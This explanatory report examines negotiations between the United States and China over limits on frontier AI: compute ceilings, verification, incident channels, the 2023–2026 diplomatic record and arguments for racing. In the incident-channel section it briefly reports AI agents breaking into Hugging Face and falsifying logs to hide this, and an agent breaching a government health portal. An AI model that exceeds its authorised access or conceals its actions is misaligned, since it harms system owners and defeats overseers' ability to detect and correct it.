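# Negotiating limits on frontier AI between major powers, and the role of third-party mediators

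## What a limit on frontier AI would restrict, and who would have to agree

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Companies in the United States and China do most of that work. The two governments held their first high-level talks about its dangers in 2023, near San Francisco, and returned to the subject at several summits in 2026. So far they have agreed only on small things. Officials, arms-control specialists and AI researchers disagree about whether rival powers could go further and restrict development of the technology itself, and about what would lead them to do so.

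In this debate, a limit is a binding restriction on developing more capable AI. The term doesn't cover hotlines between capitals or rules on how armies may use AI. Many of those who want a limit fear superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every task, because they doubt that its makers could control it. Others worry more about new weapons, mass unemployment, or a war that begins because one side is about to fall hopelessly behind. In September 2026 the White House said that President Trump and President Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, so American officials now say "SI" when they mean AI of any kind. Proposals for limits still use "superintelligence" in its older, narrower sense.

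### What goes into a frontier model

Developers build a frontier model from compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, a developer first collects and cleans an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to fit the model to those examples. Post-training then uses narrower examples and rewards for good answers to make the raw model useful. Algorithms are the methods used at each stage, and better ones produce a more capable model with the same chips.

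The usual measure of training compute is FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, the largest run it then knew of, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also found that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

Compute is the AI input that would be easiest to count under a treaty. Anyone can copy a dataset or email an algorithm, but chips are physical objects. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that large-scale training is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can also withhold chips from a particular user, inspectors can measure what chips do, and the supply chain depends on very few firms, with only one at some steps.

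Outsiders can already do some of this counting. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, runs a large AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the site's cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that it holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a common unit. Secret sites would be harder to count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes that inspectors track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for hidden buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. That method needs a complete initial count, and the present count is missing a large number of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million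 H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

Compute is also a less reliable guide to capability than it used to be. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer a question, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, to reproduce much of the stronger model's ability with little hardware. This helps followers catch up but does not directly advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy.

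### The ladder of possible agreements

The agreements under discussion range from a promise to telephone in an emergency to a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. Only the last three in the table would limit it.

| Agreement | What each side would have to do or give up | Limits development? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Warn the other side promptly of a serious AI incident | No |
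| Shared testing practice | Test models for the same dangers by comparable methods | No, unless a failed test stops the work |
| Bans on particular uses | Keep AI out of named tasks | No |
| Ceiling on training compute | Train no model with more than an agreed number of operations | Yes, but incompletely |
| Restrictions on research | Stop work on better methods of building general-purpose models | Yes |
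| Full halt | Build no more capable general-purpose model by any route | Yes |

Incident notification is the least demanding measure. In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of certain AI-related national security incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that by mid-November public statements had not made clear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

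Shared testing can come close to a limit, depending on what happens after a bad result. If the United States and China only exchanged test methods, neither would have to stop anything. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed that outside evaluators work inside laboratories with access to models in training, and that checkpoints take effect once a model shows specified dangerous abilities. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, but Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory.

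The US and China already have agreements on how AI is used. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that in November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said this had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. The other less restrictive limits wouldn't affect that competition either, because a country could keep all of these promises and still build whatever it liked.

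A ceiling on training compute is the mildest limit that would directly restrict work inside AI labs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring permission and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ceiling is one five-hundredth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, so nobody could repeat a frontier training run, though everyone could keep using existing models. The paper estimates that 100,000 H100 chips would reach the ceiling in about three hours and 100 in about four months, so inspectors would have to monitor fairly small clusters too.

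Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a ceiling on training compute would not stop progress by itself, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times Scher and colleagues' ceiling. At the estimated rate, a developer could legally train an equally capable model about fifteen months later.

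Scher and colleagues therefore argue for restricting research as well, though they concede that this is normally a bad idea. They would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars and police the rest through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, reasoning that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Research is harder to detect than a data centre, which gives off heat that a satellite can see.

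A full halt combines the ceiling with the research ban and puts large stocks of chips under inspection until the parties agree to lift the halt. Under a slowdown, which is milder, the parties hold development below an agreed pace or ceiling, which they may raise in steps.

### The necessary parties

A limit on frontier AI would have little effect unless both the United States and China agreed to it. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

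Because of this gap, an American negotiator who offers a ceiling is offering to give up a lead, while a Chinese negotiator may see the same offer as a plan to keep China in second place. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally view any American initiative on restrictions as a trap.

Other states control parts of the chip supply chain that the two powers need. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The explainer *What makes compute usage regulation promising for AI governance?* describes how TSMC relies on a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML, for the lithography machines it uses to make them. Any scheme for tracking new chips would have to start with these firms, and Taiwan's part in it would be awkward because Beijing claims the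 island as its territory.

Countries that host data centres matter because companies can rent chips abroad. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, The Straits Times reported. Developers plan large sites in Australia, Malaysia and Japan, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Host governments could license and inspect data centres, but few have laws that would help. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that their prohibitions address how people use AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

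Russia is a lesser competitor. *Инструмент не для всех* ("A tool not for everyone"), in the Moscow daily Kommersant, describes a race that the Americans and Chinese lead by a wide margin. Russia could still undermine an agreement by hosting chips where inspectors can't reach them. As a permanent member of the UN Security Council, it could also veto sanctions against a violator.

Private companies complicate an agreement between governments because they own most of what it would restrict. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so a government would have to oversee both the companies that own the chips and those that rent them. It would also have to look well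 beyond the best-known laboratories, since Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes to other users. Companies also use the same chips to earn money. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half to serve its users, so an inspector who knows where a chip is still has to find out what it is being used for.

Companies would also try to influence the terms. Finke expects those with an economic stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet whatever condition would loosen the restrictions, whether or not the danger had passed.

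### Four ideas about bargaining

A conflict is ripe when the parties are ready to negotiate seriously. Theorists often look for a mutually hurting stalemate, in which both sides believe the conflict is harming them and neither expects to win by escalating. For example, two neighbours who have spent their savings on a lawsuit over a fence may settle on terms that either would have refused at the start.

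Verification is how each party checks that the other is keeping an agreement. Scher and Thiergart say it typically works by detecting violations. For example, a landlord who bans smoking can verify compliance by fitting a smoke detector, but not by taking the tenant's word for it.

A commitment problem arises when an agreement that both sides prefer fails because both know that one of them will later have reason to break it. A restaurant owner might gladly pay for a cook's training in return for five years' work, and the cook might gladly accept. But the owner never makes the offer, because once trained, the cook could leave for a better-paid job. In arms control, the fear is of a breakout, in which one side abandons the agreement, openly or secretly, to gain a decisive lead before the other can respond. The response window is the time a country has to detect a breakout and act before that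 lead becomes decisive.

A mediator is a third party that helps rivals negotiate, with their consent and without authority to impose a settlement. Some mediators have leverage, meaning they can reward or punish the parties. Others have to rely on their access to the parties, the information they carry between them and the ideas they suggest. Unofficial experts with ties to their governments sometimes do similar work in track two dialogues, which are called track 1.5 when officials attend informally.

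People draw on these ideas to defend three views of what the United States and China should do. The first is that the two governments should begin with notification, testing and bans on certain uses, and let experience with small agreements make larger ones possible. The second is that it is safer to keep a technological lead, or to deter a rival's most dangerous projects by threatening to disrupt them, and that a limit would only put that protection at risk. The third is that only a verified halt or slowdown is a sufficient response to the danger, and that the two powers could negotiate one if their leaders came to believe in it.

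## Starting with small agreements, as the United States and China have done

People who favour starting small argue that the United States and China distrust each other too much to accept a limit on frontier AI, but face some dangers that neither can manage alone. A terrorist group could use a powerful model against either country. An AI system that malfunctions in one country could shut down a hospital in the other, whose government might mistake the accident for an attack. Agreements about such dangers would not weaken either side's position in the competition, so the two governments can make them now. By carrying them out, officials would learn whom to call, settle what their terms mean and find out whether the other side keeps its promises.

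### The case for narrow steps

Several Chinese specialists argued for starting with small agreements when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The newsletter aisafetychina summarised their articles in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and recommended work on narrow subjects where both countries plainly share the risk. Her examples were technical exchanges on evaluating models for safety, joint rehearsals for an AI emergency, talks on terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents.

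Sun Chenghao, at the same centre, wants to build on the two presidents' 2024 declaration that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. He would extend the principle to Britain, France and Russia while the United States and China work out detailed rules for applying it. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to agree on red lines for its use there.

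Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that exchanges must be reciprocal and that China would not accept a place in risk-assessment frameworks defined by the United States alone. She also wanted to limit the agenda to high-risk matters and to give developing countries a part in it. The demand for reciprocity affects shared testing, because whoever writes the tests decides which abilities count as dangerous.

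American supporters tend to start from what is politically possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September 2026 summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He reasons that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up (*US, China plan AI incident channel*, VOA). He still sees the talks as a confidence-building measure, an arrangement that reassures rivals about each other's intentions without requiring either to disarm.

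Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former US officials valued safety talks partly for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials who read this would have a reason to share little in the talks.

If supporters are right about how trust grows, agreements should become more specific or more demanding as the two sides have more contact. The official talks since 2023 are a first test of that prediction.

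### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The American account of the meeting emphasized that US officials had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese account emphasized objections to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

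Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting. aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement, which makes it the best early evidence for starting small. But the agreement covers only the decision to launch, so each country remains free to use AI in the warning and intelligence systems that would inform that decision. The two governments also held no formal discussion of AI risks for about two years after Geneva, so the Trump administration had to start the discussion again.

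The presidents of the United States and China discussed AI at the Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun formally announced that their exchanges on AI had been constructive and that the two governments would open a dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The American document on the summit was the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The long summary of it in Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but no agreement on AI.

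US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. He said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. That would restrict third parties but not the two countries' own laboratories. Beijing announced no such purpose, and its ambassador in Washington had hinted at a wider agenda. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists on US–China technology relations consulted by Stanford's DigiChina project discussed the uncertain promise of the new channels.

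Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. According to Asia Times (2026), they were still only planned in late July. The first exchange took place in September, about eighteen weeks after the summit. Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, while Chan thinks Trump felt free to approve them because he was confident that the United States was ahead.

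### The Washington summit and its two documents

On 20 September Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks on trade. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua covered AI in a single sentence at the end of its report, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent used the meetings to work on a channel for AI incidents.

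Xi then made a state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted with light edits as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The next day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI was seventh of the eight items, between cooperation against drug traffickers and the lease of two pandas to the Atlanta zoo.

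Under both documents, the governments would set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents, but the documents differ on smaller points. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said its next exchange would take place by November; the Chinese ministry called it the AI Dialogue and said in November. Both wrote of a "next" exchange, which implies that they counted the New York session as the first. The White House listed the switch to "super intelligence" among the things agreed, but the Chinese list has no such item and uses "AI" throughout. Trump himself said only that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, as quoted in ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead*.

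A disagreement over a name does little harm, but two separate lists would be a poor way to record a limit on training compute, because a difference of one word could decide whether a company had broken the rules.

The Chinese list also included a promise that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum isn't about AI, but its progress gives some idea of how fast such work goes. The militaries already have working groups for this, and one met in Washington for two days in early November. Later that month they were still working on the text, and disagreement among officials within the US administration was slowing progress, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

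### What the incident channel would have to carry

The governments agreed to a channel for incidents but did not announce what counts as one. Recent events show why they might want such a channel. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the breach was an accident or an American operation.

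Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. They would also need technical staff, he said, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

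Specialists differ on which incidents should count. Triolo suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could be enough. Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said the two leaders should hear quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments to AFP whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

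With a low threshold, companies would have to disclose a great deal about their systems and mistakes, some of it to a rival power. Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The governments would get little practice before a crisis if the threshold were high.

The recipient also might not believe the message, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack would have good reason to call it an accident. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a hotline was a step in the right direction, but that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Logs or other technical evidence would help if the two sides had agreed beforehand what to send and had people who could interpret it.

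### November: testing methods and a spoken promise

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that, besides the incident channel, he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was an American official's expectation, and China's September list does not mention testing.

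Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC News that they saw guardrails, at least at a minimal level, as positive. B.T.'s *Trump: Kunstig intelligens blev drøftet med Xi* (2026) ("Trump: AI was discussed with Xi") reported that when asked what that level was, he said they had not gone into definitions. At the summit, he also said he opposed any global regulation that would stifle AI.

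Bessent gave more specific news on CNBC the next day, when he announced the understanding on human involvement in military operations. He said both that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing its own target, but the second might not if a person had ordered the operation in which the drone was flying. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death") raised the same question, whether approval of the whole operation would be enough or a commander must confirm each strike.

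The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry did not mention any specific restriction on military systems, Centrum.cz noted. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

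Even the stricter version might change little in a war, because a human could still give the order while relying on a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington research organisation, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. Liao warned that unless the two sides define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

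The dialogue's next session was confirmed for 27 November and preparations were under way, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China–US AI dialogue begins") in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the December G20 summit in Miami.

The table places each step on the ladder of possible agreements.

| Date | Step | Form | Place on the ladder |
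|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Two separate accounts | None: an exchange of views |
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statements by both governments | Ban on a particular use |
| May 2026 | Decision to open a dialogue | Announcements by Beijing and Bessent | None: an agreement to talk |
| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Two closely matching lists | Incident notification, agreed in principle |
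| 10 November 2026 | Exchange of testing methods | Expectation in an American speech | Shared testing, not yet agreed |
| 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | Spoken, with details from the American side only | Ban on a particular use |

None of these steps limits development.

The record only modestly supports the theory of growing trust. The military understanding of 2026 covers more ground than the nuclear statement of 2024, but it is weaker because Beijing has not confirmed its terms in writing. The two years of silence after Geneva suggest that one round of talks does not automatically lead to another. On the other hand, in May the governments had decided only to talk, and in September they agreed on a channel. The contacts also continued through November, when Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting and the American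 chip company Nvidia was caught up in a spying scandal.

### Whom to call

Greer described a more practical obstacle to Al Jazeera during Xi's visit, ABP Live reported. He said most governments have no department for AI, so it is unclear whom another country should contact when something goes wrong.

Several departments in Washington handle parts of AI policy toward China. The Treasury, under Secretary Bessent, leads on relations with China and runs the AI talks. The Commerce Department issues the rules on chip exports, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote its November rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A few days earlier, Bessent had publicly faulted Commerce for leaving a company off a trade blacklist. The Pentagon handles military contacts, but Bessent announced the understanding on military operations.

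It is hard to tell from abroad who in Beijing is responsible for the new dialogue. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the competent Chinese department but did not name it, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. Her ministry had published the agreement less than two weeks before. United Daily News reports that preparations have gone through the channels used for trade consultations. He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's side of the trade talks, led the September exchange with Bessent.

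Using the trade talks to discuss AI has advantages, since Bessent and He already meet and both can reach their presidents. But AI then shares an agenda with tariffs and farm goods, and a quarrel over those could stop the AI talks too.

This arrangement may be good enough for an incident channel, because a trade official can pass on a warning. But to enforce a limit, the office in charge would have to order a company to stop a training run, admit foreign inspectors to the company's data centres and answer for what they found. Neither government has a single body with authority over all of frontier AI, so American and Chinese negotiators who agreed on a ceiling would each still have to assemble the power to enforce it at home.

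### Groundwork or substitute

People who think the danger is close consider small agreements too slow. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress must pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027. The process between the United States and China is too slow for that timetable. It took eighteen weeks to hold its first exchange, and no definition of an incident has been announced yet.

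Critics also fear that small agreements take the place of larger ones, because a president who has announced that humans will stay in control can tell worried voters that he has acted. Bessent gave this fear some support when he presented the Shenzhen understanding as a major achievement of Trump's trip and said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead.

Supporters can answer that the small agreements did not replace a limit, because none was on offer. Both presidents had already resisted calls from parts of the American technology industry to slow down, and Chan and McGuire, who know the politics of the relationship well, think little more can be achieved at present. Nothing in the talks so far shows that either leader rejected a limit because a hotline was available. The claim that small agreements take the place of limits is therefore plausible but unproven.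 The complaint about time is harder to answer, and it would remain even if every small step succeeded.

Supporters also say that limits would need the channels that small agreements build. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. CBS News reported a similar view among analysts of the September summit, who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Some steps would do more than others to prepare for limits. A compute ceiling would need the same reporting duties, agreed definitions and technical staff that Triolo wants for an incident channel, and any agreement to stop work after a dangerous result would need common tests. A general declaration about human control would not provide any of these.

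Small agreements also differ in how much they reveal about a rival's reliability. A government learns little when its rival keeps a promise it had no reason to break, such as a promise not to let a machine start a war, which few leaders would want anyway. Reporting an incident reveals more, because it means admitting to a competitor that one's own company has lost control of something. A government that reported promptly and accurately, even when doing so was embarrassing and hurt its industry, would give the other side a reason to trust it with a larger agreement. By that measure, the incident channel is worth more than the broader promise made in Shenzhen, provided that the two governments finish it and set the reporting threshold low enough to cover incidents they would rather hide.

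## The view that a lead or deterrence is safer than an agreement

Senior officials in Washington and Beijing are willing to make small agreements, but they want to stay free to build more powerful models. American officials argue that a country is safer holding the strongest AI than relying on a rival's promise not to build it. Some strategists think the two powers can do without a treaty because each could wreck the other's most dangerous projects, so neither would dare to start one.

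### Washington's case for staying ahead

When Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea, but President Trump rejected it. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also called the warnings a hoax, and if he believes that, he has no reason to make concessions to avoid the danger.

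In early September, Bessent said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race and that nothing else would matter if it pulled away, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He therefore thinks the United States has to keep going. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said in remarks quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, he added that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported.

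A lead could work as a defence because whoever has the stronger model can use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have a model good enough to exploit them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by two government centres, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, was significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the latest frontier models. Defenders with American models therefore had a head start, but it may be short. UK AISI has estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A lead also doesn't protect a country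 from its own AI systems, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were American.

David Sacks, an investor who used to direct Trump's AI policy, objects that limits would protect established companies from newer rivals, and he accused Amodei of seeking this kind of "regulatory capture". Sacks wrote that any company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission. Bessent has given Congress a similar warning about the large laboratories, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. The companies reply that slowing down alone puts a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had recently slowed down and that this had hurt its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

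Bessent's point that China won't pause is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone, but it doesn't count against a limit that binds both countries. To reject such a limit, the administration would have to argue that China would cheat, or that the United States has more to gain from winning than from a truce. Bessent seems to believe the latter. He told Congress that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this".

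### Why Beijing also refuses

Amodei's essay proposed stricter chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and better security at AI companies, followed by negotiations with China. *Targeting China's AI*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, called this a "Cold War playbook" and said Amodei wanted to choke off China first and bargain afterwards. In a more restrained response, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). A month earlier, China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) had described American chip restrictions as part of a containment strategy.

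Even a Chinese official who feared superintelligence might object to this order of events. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. She asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington was restricting China's access to advanced chips.

Some Chinese objections would remain even if the chip controls disappeared. Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model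 R&D?* (2026) raised the same suspicion as Sacks about vested interests, noting that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before calling for a pause in June.

Beijing treats the risks as real. China's minister of state security named six of them in September, including a threat to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). An updated Chinese safety framework calls for monitoring whether AI could escape human control (Mint, *AI development pace debate grows*). Chinese experts have also argued against racing, saying that a "winner" could not escape the risks (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

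Gao's position may allow a narrow limit. He would restrict systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which might include an AI that builds its own successor. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross such a line.

The American and Chinese governments mostly object to different kinds of pause. Washington opposes stopping while China continues, and a limit that bound both sides would meet that objection. But it would strengthen Beijing's objection that a freeze would leave China permanently second, with the chip controls still in place.

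### How large the lead is

Bessent says that China is "probably many years behind" on chips, but also warns that it might pull away on AI. Both could be true, because a country that is far behind in chips can still be close behind in AI models.

Epoch AI measures the lead in models by how long Chinese developers take to match an American model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI similarly estimated the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry* reports DeepSeek's own estimate. Other comparisons give the difference between two scores on the same day. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) takes its figure from Stanford's AI Index, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) from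 Bloomberg Intelligence, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For compute, Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research organisation.

| Measure | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time to match American models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
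| DeepSeek V4 Pro, government tests, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4, its maker's own estimate | About 3 to 6 months | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Users' votes on answers, March 2026 | 2.7% | Caixin Global |
| LiveBench score, September 2026 | 3% | The Business Times |
| Artificial Analysis index, late November 2026 | 65 points to 47 | Tom's Hardware |
| Training compute | About 16 times as much | Heffernan |

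The percentages make the lead look smaller than it is. The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464, but the scale has no natural zero, so the percentage difference between them means little. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. Many voters may be asking questions that both models can answer.

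The measured gap also depends on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding, writing the part of a website that users see. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, the same model scored about 39% while some American models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The gap also varies with the date of the comparison and looks smallest just after a Chinese release. The three leading American developers all released stronger models in November, which helps explain the wide gap in the latest index, although Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its method.

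Six to eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gap in general ability, though the gap varies widely between tasks. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two or three months, but independent tests that combine many tasks don't support a figure that low.

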